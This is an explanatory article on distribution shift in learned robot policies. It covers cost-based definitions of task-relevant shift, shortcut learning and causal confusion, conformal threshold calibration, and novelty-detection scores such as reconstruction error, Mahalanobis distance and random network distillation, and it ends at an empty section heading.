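# Task-relevant and task-irrelevant distribution shift in learned robot policies, and why generic detectors raise false alarms

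## Learned robot policies, distribution shift and detectors

A learned robot policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Engineers fit it to data instead of writing its rules by hand, and the data come from a limited range of objects, rooms and lighting. The robot will eventually meet conditions outside that range. Some make it fail, such as when an arm that learned to lift mugs drops a bowl. Others, such as a new wall colour, may not make it perform any worse. A change in conditions is task-relevant if it makes the policy in use perform worse on average, and task-irrelevant if it does not.

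Engineers can guard against failure by running a detector alongside the policy. The detector raises an alarm so that the robot stops or a person steps in. Many detectors measure how unusual the scene is. Unusual scenes often coincide with failures, but not always, so a detector that reacts to everything new will interrupt robots that were doing fine. Researchers disagree about whether an alarm should respond to any departure from the training data, only to a drop in performance, or to the policy's uncertainty about which action to take.

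### A robot arm that lifts mugs

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up mugs. The policy's *observation* is a depth map from a camera above the table, an image of 128 by 128 points that each record a distance. From this, the policy computes an *action*, which consists of the position the gripper should move to and the angle at which it should close. The *environment* is everything outside the robot that affects the outcome, here the mug's shape, size and position. For a drone in the same paper, it is the obstacles and the wind. An observation can leave out parts of the environment. A mug's colour belongs to the environment, but a depth map records only distances, so the policy never receives the colour.

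A *run* (also called a "rollout" or "episode" in papers) is one complete attempt at the task. Each run is given a *cost* between 0 and 1. In the mug task, the cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug by 10 cm without the palm of the gripper touching it, and 1 otherwise. Costs can also be graded. The drone's cost is 0 as long as it keeps a set distance from every obstacle, and rises towards 1 as it comes closer. The *expected cost* is the average cost over all the environments that a given source might supply. For a pass-or-fail task such as lifting a mug, it equals the failure rate.

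The mug policy acts once per run. Most newer policies for handling objects take a new observation after every few movements and plan another short sequence of actions. A run therefore has many points at which something can go wrong or a detector can raise an alarm.

One of two common ways to obtain a policy is learning from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the person's for the same observations. The basic form of this method is behaviour cloning. In a study of surgical robots, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one operator recorded 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each task on the real machine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and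 colleagues, 2026) describes how behaviour cloning also produces many of the current general-purpose policies. These include vision-language-action models, which start from a network that already handles images and text and then learn to act from large collections of robot data.

In learning by trial, the robot attempts the task, usually in simulation, and the training program adjusts the policy to lower the cost. Farid and colleagues tuned their mug policy this way on 500 mugs of varying size.

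Neither method gives much assurance about conditions unlike those in the training data. Farid and colleagues showed, with 99% confidence, that their policy's expected cost is at most 0.1, but this bound applies only to mugs and positions from the same source as the 500 used in training, because the calculation treats those 500 as random draws from that source. The bound doesn't cover bowls, and even consistent success with mugs wouldn't show whether the policy can lift them.

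A small error by a policy trained on demonstrations can also move the gripper to a place where the operator never had it. The next action is then less reliable, and the errors compound. The policy can therefore encounter unusual observations even when nothing in the environment has changed. Agia's doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), lists compounding errors among the reasons learned policies fail outside their training distribution.

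### Familiar or novel, success or failure

Training environments come from some distribution, such as certain mugs in certain places with certain probabilities. *Distribution shift* is a difference between that distribution and the one at deployment. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give household robots as a case where shift is certain, since pots, pans and styles of clothing vary from home to home and homes differ from the laboratory. They distinguish *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, from *concept shift*, in which the process behind the data changes. Mugs in new positions are a covariate shift. Wet mugs are closer to a concept shift, because a grip that held a dry mug may slip even though the depth map may look the same.

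Data from a different distribution is usually called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no agreed definition. Most authors apply it to any novel data, while Farid and colleagues reserve it for shifts that raise the policy's expected cost.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) states the premise behind monitoring novelty, which is that neural networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data. This holds on average, but not in every run. Suppose the mug arm now has an ordinary colour camera.

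- A mug much like the training mugs stands on the table, and the arm lifts it. The conditions are familiar and the run succeeds.
- Another such mug slips, because the gripper closed slightly off centre. The conditions are familiar and the run fails.
- Someone lays a green cloth on the table, a colour absent from the training data, and the arm lifts the mug all the same. The conditions are novel and the run succeeds.
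- A bowl takes the mug's place, and the gripper cannot hold it. The conditions are novel and the run fails.

A detector that responds only to novelty handles two of these cases correctly. It raises no alarm when the arm lifts the mug from the bare table, and it raises one for the bowl. But it raises a false alarm for the green cloth and misses the failure when the mug slips.

Learned robot policies often fail in familiar conditions and succeed in novel ones. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted their test runs by whether the conditions were familiar and whether the policy succeeded. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colour. The policy succeeded in 89% of 100 familiar runs and 57% of 300 runs with altered block sizes or box positions. In a task that required pushing a T-shaped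 object into place, the success rate was only 40% in familiar runs and 29% in runs that included altered shapes and sizes.

The block-sorting figures also show that judging a shift as a whole can give a different answer from judging a single run. Altering the blocks and boxes raised the failure rate from 11% to 43%, so the shift was harmful overall. But most runs under it still succeeded, and an alarm in any of those was a false alarm for that run.

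Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors of a model's predictions by whether they discard wrong predictions, because excellent results at spotting novel inputs can give a false impression of safety. Römer and colleagues (2026) write that, for general-purpose robot policies, a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of coming failure.

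In practice, novelty and failure are harder to separate than the four cases suggest. A failing run often becomes unusual as it goes wrong. For example, a mug may be lying on its side when it was upright in every successful run. A novelty detector may therefore catch some failures that began in familiar conditions, though perhaps only after the mug has fallen.

### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector has two parts, a *score* and a *threshold*. The score is a single number, computed at each moment of the run, that is meant to be higher when things are less normal. The detector raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold. The detector in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has this design, as do many others.

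Detectors differ mostly in what their score measures. The score may measure how far the current image is from the images in successful runs, or how much several networks trained on the same data disagree about the next action. A detector is *generic* if its score measures only how unusual an input or output is, not how it affects the task. Raising the threshold on any of these scores leads to fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

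Researchers grade a detector by letting the policy finish its runs and comparing the alarms with the outcomes. A run counts as flagged if the detector's score crosses the threshold even once. The following 20 runs are invented.

| Run | Number of runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mug, lifted | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Mug on green cloth, lifted | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Familiar mug, dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
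| Bowl, dropped | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failed runs that the detector flags. It flagged four of the five failed runs, so the TPR is 80%. The *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of successful runs that it does not flag, here 9 of 15, or 60%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two rates, here 70%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all runs that the detector judged correctly, would be misleading here. This detector judged 13 of the 20 runs correctly, or 65%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have judged 15 correctly, or 75%, without catching any failures, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

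*Detection time* is the time of the first alarm in a failed run that the detector catches. If a run may last 20 seconds and the four alarms for the bowls came after 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, the mean detection time is 7 seconds, or 0.35 of the maximum. Detection time means little without the other measures. Römer and colleagues (2025) remark that a detector that flags every run at the first moment has a perfect detection time, and that one that decides only at the last moment will probably be accurate, but its alarms come too late to prevent anything.

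The TNR also depends heavily on which successful runs the testers include. Without the five runs on the green cloth, the same detector and threshold would have a TNR of 90%. A high TNR from tests in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence about how the detector responds to harmless novelty.

A detector that flagged every altered scene and no familiar ones would still raise many false alarms in the block-sorting runs. Based on the published success rates, it would flag 129 of the 140 failed runs, a TPR of 92%, but leave only 89 of the 260 successful runs unflagged, a TNR of 34%. Its balanced accuracy for predicting failure would be 63%.

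Tests on real robots tend to be small. Agia's test on a chair-pushing robot used ten successful and ten failed runs, so one run could change the false-alarm rate or the detection rate by ten percentage points. In a test this small, a difference of that size between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

### Setting the threshold

The most direct way to set a threshold would be to use examples of both success and failure. But Römer and colleagues (2025) point out that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many ways to fail to collect examples of them all. The usual solution is *conformal calibration*, which needs only successful runs. The simple version that Huang and colleagues use works as follows for the mug arm.

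1. Run the policy in its normal conditions and keep, say, 19 runs that succeed. This is the calibration set.
2. Compute the score at every moment of each run, and note only the highest value in each. One high moment is enough to flag a run, so the peak is what counts.
3. Sort the 19 peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the share of successful runs in which a false alarm is tolerable, for instance 5%. Add one to the number of runs, multiply by 0.95 and round up. The result, 20 × 0.95 = 19, is the place in the sorted list at which to read off the threshold. With 19 runs it is the highest peak of all.

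This works because nothing distinguishes a twentieth successful run of the same kind from the other 19 in advance, so its peak is as likely as any other to be the highest of the 20. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore one in 20, or 5%. This holds whatever the score measures and however its values are spread. With 99 runs, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest peak, and a few unusual runs would no longer determine it.

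The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten runs, a new run has a one in 11 chance of producing the highest peak, so the method cannot guarantee a rate below about 9%. Agia set his threshold for the chair-pushing robot at the 95th percentile of ten runs, which implies a 5% false-alarm rate that ten runs cannot guarantee.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. A particular set of 19 may by chance contain no high peaks, which makes the threshold too low. About one in seven sets of this size would give a threshold that more than 10% of later successful runs exceed.

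Some detectors vary the threshold over the run, because scores often start low and rise as the task proceeds. Xu and colleagues do this, and Römer and colleagues (2025) tested both fixed and varying thresholds. With a varying threshold, a detector can flag a score that is high for that point in the run but would be ordinary later.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A score of random noise would also satisfy it, raising false alarms in 5% of successful runs and catching only about 5% of failures. The share of failures a detector catches depends on the score, and only tests on failed runs can measure it.

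The guarantee also holds only for new runs of the same kind as the calibration runs, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If all 19 calibration runs took place on a bare table, a run on the green cloth does not meet this condition, even if the arm lifts the mug without trouble.

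## What makes a change in the environment task-relevant

A repainted wall and a wet mug are both changes in the environment, and telling the harmless one from the harmful one takes a rule. Farid and colleagues base theirs on cost. Let D be the distribution that supplied the training environments and D′ the one that supplies the environments at deployment. Write C(π, D) for the expected cost of the policy π over environments from D. The deployment environments are out of distribution for π if

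C(π, D′) > C(π, D)

and within distribution if C(π, D′) ≤ C(π, D). For the mug arm, whose cost is always 0 or 1, the rule compares two failure rates. If the arm drops 8% of the mugs in training environments and 30% of those in somebody's kitchen, the kitchen is out of distribution. If it drops 8% in the kitchen too, the kitchen is within distribution, however different it looks.

Farid and colleagues illustrate the rule with a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. In a room with brighter walls, the drone performs as well as before, so the room counts as within distribution. A room with more obstacles counts as out of distribution if the drone comes closer to obstacles, on average, than it did in training.

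### What follows from a rule based on cost

Whether a change in the environment is harmful depends on the policy and the cost function as well as on the change itself. Suppose two mug-lifting arms have colour cameras, but one was trained only on a white table and the other on tables of twenty colours. A green cloth may make the first arm miss and leave the second unaffected. As for the cost function, Farid and colleagues count a lift as a failure if the mug touches the palm of the gripper. Taller mugs might touch the palm more often without slipping, which would be harmful under this cost function but harmless under one that checks only whether the mug leaves the table. Retraining the policy or redefining failure can therefore make a previously harmless shift harmful.

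A shift that makes the task easier counts as within distribution. In simulation, Farid and colleagues trained a drone among nine obstacles and then tested it among four at random positions. The scenes were much emptier, but the expected cost was only 0.02 lower. "Harmless" would be a better term than "within distribution" for this case, since the environments do come from a different distribution.

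A policy can still be unsafe under a harmless shift, because the rule compares the policy with its own record, not with a standard of good performance. The policy that Römer and colleagues (2025) tested on pushing a T-shaped object failed in 60% of its familiar runs, so a shift under which it still failed in 60% of runs would count as harmless. If a policy always fails, no shift can be harmful by this rule, since the cost cannot rise above 1.

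The average failure rate can also stay about the same when a shift helps in some places and does damage in others. Suppose the mug arm, now with a colour camera, fails in 10% of training environments, and a manufacturer sells it to households with a new type of lamp. In 80% of the kitchens the lamp removes a glare, and the failure rate falls to 2%. In the other 20% it throws a shadow across the mug, and the failure rate rises to 40%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.096, or 9.6%. This is slightly below the 10% in training, so the shift counts as harmless, although the arm now fails four times as often in one household in five. Treating the two groups of kitchens as separate distributions would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think of the grouping and collect enough runs in each group.

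Read literally, the rule counts a shift as harmful even if it raises the failure rate only from 10% to 10.1%. Real shifts vary in degree. In training, the mugs stood within a square 10 cm wide. When Farid and colleagues widened this range to 50 cm in steps on the real arm, the share of failed grasps grew with it, with no obvious point at which the shift began to matter.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, deal with this by counting a shift as harmful only if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. They study predictive models in general and define risk as the expected loss of a model's predictions, which corresponds to expected cost here. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a policy that failed in 10% of training environments could fail in up to 15% of deployment environments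 before the shift counted as harmful.

The same tolerance would let a policy's failure rate rise from 1% to 6%, six times as many failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas also offer a relative version, in which the risk may grow by a set proportion, and mention a fixed limit, such as a warning whenever accuracy falls below 80%. Only the fixed limit guards against a policy that was poor to begin with, and none of the three removes the problem with averages.

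### Judging one input at a time

Averaging over D′ hides fewer differences in performance when D′ covers fewer environments. In the extreme case, D′ contains a single input, and all that matters is whether the model handles it correctly. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose a definition of this kind for classifiers that assign each image to one of a fixed list of categories, and they call it model-specific. Under this definition, a detector should accept an image x if the deployed classifier f gives it its true category y, so that f(x) = y, and reject it if f(x) ≠ y.

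A detector should always reject an image from a category that the classifier never learned, because the classifier has no correct answer to give. Whether it should reject a pencil sketch of a familiar category depends on the classifier, since a robust one may recognise a sketch that a weaker one does not. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether detectors should reject such images. Real classifiers get some of them right and others wrong. Averly and Chao point out that rejecting all of them would be correct only if the classifier got every one wrong, and accepting all of them only if it got every one right.

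Averly and Chao agree with Farid and colleagues that whether a change is task-relevant depends on the model in use, but they disagree about familiar inputs. Averly and Chao want a detector to reject a familiar image if the classifier gets it wrong. Farid and colleagues' cost-based rule counts a distribution as out of distribution only if its expected cost exceeds that of the training distribution, so the training distribution itself never qualifies. In the block-sorting task of Römer and colleagues (2025), the altered blocks and boxes are a harmful shift under the cost-based rule. Averly and Chao's model-specific definition would accept the altered runs that succeeded and reject the familiar runs that failed.

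The model-specific definition suits robots less well than classifiers. A classifier's output can be checked against the image's one true category, but many different grasps can lift the same mug, so only the outcome of the run shows whether the policy succeeded. Many newer policies also choose their actions partly at random, so a mug in a given place has a failure rate rather than a fixed label of success or failure. The policy may lift it on one attempt and drop it on the next.

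### Features that should not matter but do

People who call a new wall colour irrelevant often mean something other than cost. They mean that the right way to lift a mug has nothing to do with the wall, which anyone can judge from the task without running a policy. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state this formally. They divide everything that shapes an observation into factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and factors v, such as the background and the camera's viewpoint. The correct action depends on u alone:

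p(action | u, v) = p(action | u)

Xing and colleagues call the factors in v "task-irrelevant", but Farid and colleagues use the same term for a shift that does not affect performance. Calling the factors in v *goal-irrelevant* keeps the two meanings apart. The label depends on the goal. The table's colour is goal-irrelevant when the task is to lift a mug, but not when the instruction is to put the mug on the green table.

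The two meanings coincide as long as the policy ignores v. But suppose the table was white in every demonstration with the mug on the left and green in every demonstration with the mug on the right. A network can then reproduce the demonstrations from the table's colour alone. A policy that does this will reach to the right when the mug is on the left side of a green table. The colour is goal-irrelevant, yet a change of colour is harmful for this policy. Xing and colleagues call reliance on such features *shortcut learning*.

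Conversely, a goal-relevant change does not always hurt performance. Moving a mug by 5 cm is goal-relevant because it changes the correct action, but a policy that has learned to track the mug's position performs as well as before.

Xing and colleagues induced a shortcut in a policy on a real robot arm. They took π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large collections of robot data, and fine-tuned it on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint, object and instruction. They then gave it the second set's instruction with the camera at the first set's viewpoint. Both had appeared in training, but never together. The policy often carried out the first task instead, and it succeeded in only 20% of such mismatched tests.

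Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%, and the policy no longer picked its task based on the viewpoint. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised the success rate to 55%.

The paper also has a formula for how strongly such data tie v to u. Suppose there are two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no viewpoints and no object positions, and that viewpoint and position vary independently within each set. The viewpoint then reveals which set a demonstration comes from, and nothing more. That is one bit of information about the position. Xing and colleagues divide this shared information by the average of the total variety in viewpoints and in positions, and the result is

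4 / (4 + H),

where H is the sum of four entropies, one for the viewpoints and one for the positions in each set. Entropy measures variety in bits. With a single viewpoint and a single position per set, H is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each set, every entropy is 2 bits, H is 8, and the result falls to one third.

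More variety weakens the link only if viewpoint and position stay independent within each set. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One of their policies then failed whenever they mismatched viewpoint and task.

Work on *causal confusion* describes the same problem in terms of cause and effect. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera with a view of both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver's behaviour almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but it drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The same network with the dashboard masked out drives well. The failure can appear as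 soon as the policy takes over from the human driver, even if nothing about the road or the car changes.

Testing on more demonstrations does not expose the shortcut, since the light and the braking also occur together there. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied so much that this gap alone would be weak evidence, but the network also did worse on distance driven and human interventions. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong when they printed the previous action on the screen.

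In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to pull a particular book off a shelf. The demonstrations showed two ways of doing this, and horizontal pulling was more common in front of a white background. The researchers tested the policy in front of that background, with slight changes to the other books. The policy often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of runs. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations to weaken the link between horizontal pulling and the white background, it succeeded in 84%.

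A goal-irrelevant feature can cause failures even when it is familiar and doesn't change, as the white background did in this test. It can also be hard to identify as the cause. A competing method for selecting demonstrations, which learned to tell failed states from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book instead.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a two-armed robot trained to pass a cube from one gripper to the other performed drastically worse after a mild change in its surroundings. The policy had learned to base its actions on the surroundings as well as on the cube.

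Many of these experiments deliberately made a shortcut available, so they show that policies take shortcuts when the data allow it, but not how often ordinary data do. There is some evidence from data that were not arranged this way. Xing and colleagues asked three general-purpose policies, all trained on the large public collection Open X-Embodiment, to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently went for a coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that, because the collection is so large, they cannot say which of its features the policies relied on. Calling a shift harmless because the changed feature ought not to matter therefore assumes that the policy does not rely on that feature, which only tests can confirm. Later experiments have measured how much changes of colour, lighting and texture reduce performance.

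### Where a change can stop mattering

A change in the scene can alter the sensor readings, which alter the encoder's output, then the robot's action, and finally the outcome of the task. If any of these is unaffected, the change does no harm by this route.

The sensor may not record it, as with a mug's colour and a depth camera.

If the sensor records the change, the encoder may still discard it. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the policy uses. An encoder trained on tables of many colours may produce nearly the same embedding for all of them. Engineers can also design a policy to ignore parts of the observation, as de Haan and colleagues did. Their policy multiplies each factor in the observation by 1 or 0 before using it, and a factor multiplied by 0 cannot influence the action. They trained one network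 to work with all 2ⁿ possible settings of 1s and 0s for n factors. They then looked for the best setting by running the policy and comparing its rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the settings led to different actions. In the driving example, the right setting would multiply the dashboard light by 0.

A change in the environment may alter a policy's embedding without changing its action. Farid and colleagues' drone chooses from a fixed set of recorded manoeuvres. Its network assigns the manoeuvres scores that add up to 1. Suppose a new arrangement of obstacles lowers the score for a left turn from 0.70 to 0.55 and raises the score for a right turn from 0.30 to 0.45. If the drone flies the manoeuvre with the highest score, it turns left in both cases. If a policy instead outputs exact gripper positions, small changes in the embedding will usually shift its movements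 a little.

Finally, a different action may still produce an equally good outcome. A gripper that closes 3 mm further to the left will often lift the mug just as well. Similarly, the drone's cost is 0 unless it comes within a threshold distance of an obstacle, where the cost is 1 minus the drone's closest distance divided by the threshold. If the drone used to pass obstacles at 600 mm and now passes them at 400 mm, the cost stays at 0 with a threshold of 300 mm, rises from 0 to 0.2 with a threshold of 500 mm, and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 with a threshold of 1,000 mm. Farid and colleagues tried thresholds from 100 to 1,000 mm and trained a new policy for each, so the flight paths in their experiments could also differ between thresholds.

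A run can tolerate more deviation at some points than at others. A gripper 2 cm off course has time to correct itself while it is approaching the mug, but not when it closes. *What Matters, When?* (2026) therefore examines both which visual features confuse a policy about its target and when in a run that confusion begins to affect its behaviour.

Some changes do harm without appearing in the sensor data, because the environment acts on the robot's body as well as its camera. Farid and colleagues pointed a fan at the real drone and found that its cost rose as they increased the wind to about 5 metres per second. A depth image contains no information about wind, so the policy could not allow for it when choosing a manoeuvre. The wet mug that slips from the arm's usual grip is a similar case.

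## The view that any departure from the training data deserves an alarm

A robot arm trained to lift mugs only from a bare table may well lift one from a green cloth. On the cautious view, an alarm is still right, because there was no evidence beforehand that the arm would succeed. Even the bound that Farid and colleagues proved for their mug policy covers only the distribution that the training data came from. On this view, an operator who lets the arm continue in other conditions is relying on luck, even if every run succeeds.

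Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, take this position for a network that steers a car from camera images. Their detector checks whether an image resembles the training images, and they say they don't aim to determine whether the steering angle is correct. They accept that the network may steer correctly on an unfamiliar road, but they would still not trust its output there.

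A network's confidence is a poor substitute for this check. According to *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020), classifiers that label terrain passable or impassable tend to be overconfident about terrain unlike their training data, and a robot acting on their predictions can fail catastrophically. The paper instead proposes an anomaly detector that learns from the robot's own experience.

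Novelty detection also has the practical advantage of not needing to know how well each run went. Farid and colleagues have to assume that the robot can measure this, which is easy when the task is lifting a mug but harder when it is wiping a table. A novelty detector can also raise an alarm at the first image, before the arm has moved, while a detector based on performance has to wait for at least one run to go badly.

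A detector that flags any departure from the training data also needs no examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports that a single policy for placing a square nut on a peg failed in six ways, including dropping the nut early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted on the peg. The demonstrations contain only successes, so all six failures depart from the training data, and one score might catch them all. Xu and colleagues also observed that successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures, in which case some apparent false alarms would be at least partly justified.

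However, nobody can apply the view literally, because a camera never records exactly the same image twice and so every observation departs from the training data in some way. The training data also provides some evidence about situations outside it. If an arm has worked on tables of twenty colours, its owner has some reason to expect it to work on a twenty-first. Applying the view therefore requires a measure of how far an observation can be from the training data before that evidence runs out. Different novelty scores measure this in different ways.

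### What Richter and Roy's robot did after an alarm

Richter and Roy built an early robot on this principle in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017). Chen and colleagues describe it as a model race car that drove through a hallway. The work aimed to make navigation faster. Richter's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, explains that most planners restrict a robot to the parts of the map it has already observed, so it must slow down before every blind corner to be able to stop within that space. Richter's planner uses a learned model of how likely each manoeuvre is to end in a collision, including manoeuvres that lead beyond what the robot can observe. If past hallways usually continued round the corner, the robot can take the corner faster.

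This only works in places like those in the training data. Richter and Roy therefore added an autoencoder, a second network that checks whether each camera image is familiar. The robot relied on its learned predictions when images were familiar, driving 50% faster than a safe baseline, and reverted to a safe prior behaviour when they were novel, without stopping. The system labelled the images it collected on the way and used them as training data, so a novel kind of hallway could become familiar. Richter reports that the robot can even start with no training, in which case everything is novel and it drives cautiously until it has learned enough to go faster.

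A needless alarm delays this robot only briefly. If a corridor takes 30 seconds at the higher speed, it takes 45 at the safe one, so the alarm wastes at most 15 seconds. The robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) has a similar fallback. It avoids pedestrians more cautiously when its observations of them are novel, which made it safer in simulation than a robot that ignored its uncertainty. A robot arm that handles mugs usually has no slower behaviour known to be safe. It has to stop or call a person, so the case for an alarm at every departure is weaker.

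### Scores computed from pixels

Richter and Roy's autoencoder works on the camera image itself. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains why this reveals novelty. The list is too short to hold every possible image, so training produces a compression that suits the training images, and other images should come out badly. The score is the *reconstruction error*, the mean squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image y over all K pixels:

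MSE(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Richter and Roy's detector classed an image as novel if its error was above the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images.

Chen and colleagues object that such an autoencoder also has to reproduce details that should not affect steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs. They note that Richter and Roy expected the method to work less well on varied scenes such as real roads. Chen and colleagues change the method in two ways. First, they pass the image through the steering network and extract a mask of the pixels that contributed most to the steering angle. The autoencoder receives this mask instead of the image and compresses its 9,600 pixels into 16 numbers. Second, they replace the squared difference with the *structural similarity index*, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for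 identical images.

The second change strongly affects which images count as novel. Chen and colleagues brightened one copy of a photograph and added random noise to another, giving them nearly the same squared error (90.6 and 91.7). The structural similarity to the original was 0.98 for the brightened copy and 0.64 for the noisy one. A detector based on squared error would treat the two copies as about equally novel, while one based on structural similarity would hardly react to the brightening.

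In their main test, Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on masks from a public dataset of real driving in California and then gave it 500 images from an indoor model-car track. It classed all 500 as novel. That is a good result by the standard of this view, but the test was easy because the two sources differ so much. It also measured only whether the detector could tell the datasets apart, not how well the network would have steered on the track.

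### Scores computed in an embedding

Most recent detectors for robot policies start from e, the policy's embedding of the observation.

*Mahalanobis distance* compares e with the average training embedding μ:

M(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It is used to measure distance relative to the spread of the training data. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 in training. An observation that differs from the average by 5 in only the first number has a distance of 5, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 0.5.

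*Nearest-neighbour distance* needs no average. It is the distance from e to the k-th closest training embedding:

d(e) = ‖e − e₍ₖ₎‖

A nearest-neighbour detector treats an observation as novel if its embedding is far from every embedding in the training data. A common variant uses the angle between embeddings instead of the distance. Nearest-neighbour detection has an advantage over Mahalanobis distance when the training data form separate groups. If mugs on the left and mugs on the right give two distinct clusters of embeddings, a point halfway between them can coincide with the average of all the embeddings. Its Mahalanobis distance is then 0, although no training embedding is near it.

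*PCA-kmeans*, a related method that Xu and colleagues used as a baseline, takes less compute. It reduces the embeddings to their main directions of variation, groups them into 64 clusters, and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

A *normalizing flow* estimates how probable an observation is under the training distribution. It is a network that learns a reversible mapping from observations to random noise with a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density p(z) is known exactly. If the flow maps an observation o to the noise vector z, then

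log p(o) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂o)|

Here o contains the embeddings of the camera images and the robot's measurements of its own position. A low log p(o) means that observations like o were rare in training. The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around o. In the type of flow that Xu and colleagues used, this correction is hard to estimate when observations consist of many numbers. Their score, *logpZO*, leaves it out and uses only the noise.

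1. Mix observations from successful demonstrations with random noise z in varying proportions: o[s] = o + s(z − o), where s runs from 0 (all observation) to 1 (all noise).
2. Train a network f to predict the direction from the observation to the noise, given only the mixture: f(o[s], s) ≈ z − o.
3. During a run, take a single step from the new observation to get an estimate of its noise: ẑ = o + f(o, 0).
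4. Use the squared length ‖ẑ‖² as the score.

The density of Gaussian noise is proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²), so a long ẑ is improbable. Xu and colleagues expect familiar observations to give estimates that resemble ordinary noise, and novel observations to give longer ones.

The single step in logpZO closely resembles computing an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but on embeddings instead of pixels. At s = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so if the noise was independent of the observation, the network's best prediction uses the average noise vector, which is zero. Training therefore pushes f(o, 0) towards −o and the score towards 0. In effect, the network learns to reproduce its input with the sign reversed, and the score is the error in that reproduction.

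*Random network distillation* (RND) also relies on a network's errors.

1. Create a *target network* g with random weights and never change it.
2. Train a *predictor network* f to reproduce the output of g on observations from successful runs.
3. During a run, use the difference between the two as the score: s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

The outputs of g are arbitrary, and the predictor can match them only where it has had examples, so a large difference suggests an unfamiliar observation. Römer and colleagues (2025) built both networks on top of the policy's own fixed encoder. They argue that an unusual embedding is a better sign of failure than an unusual raw image. Because the encoder was already trained, they could fit the predictor with only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

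A robot can compute these scores fast enough to use them while it moves. Xu and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per step for logpZO on the nut task, and 1.45 seconds for a detector that compares 256 sampled action sequences.

How well a score predicts failure depends on its formula as well as on where it is measured. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these scores on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in simulated tasks. On the tasks available for fitting the detectors, balanced accuracy at predicting failure ranged from 0.53 for RND to 0.76 for nearest-neighbour distance.

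### Scores computed from the output

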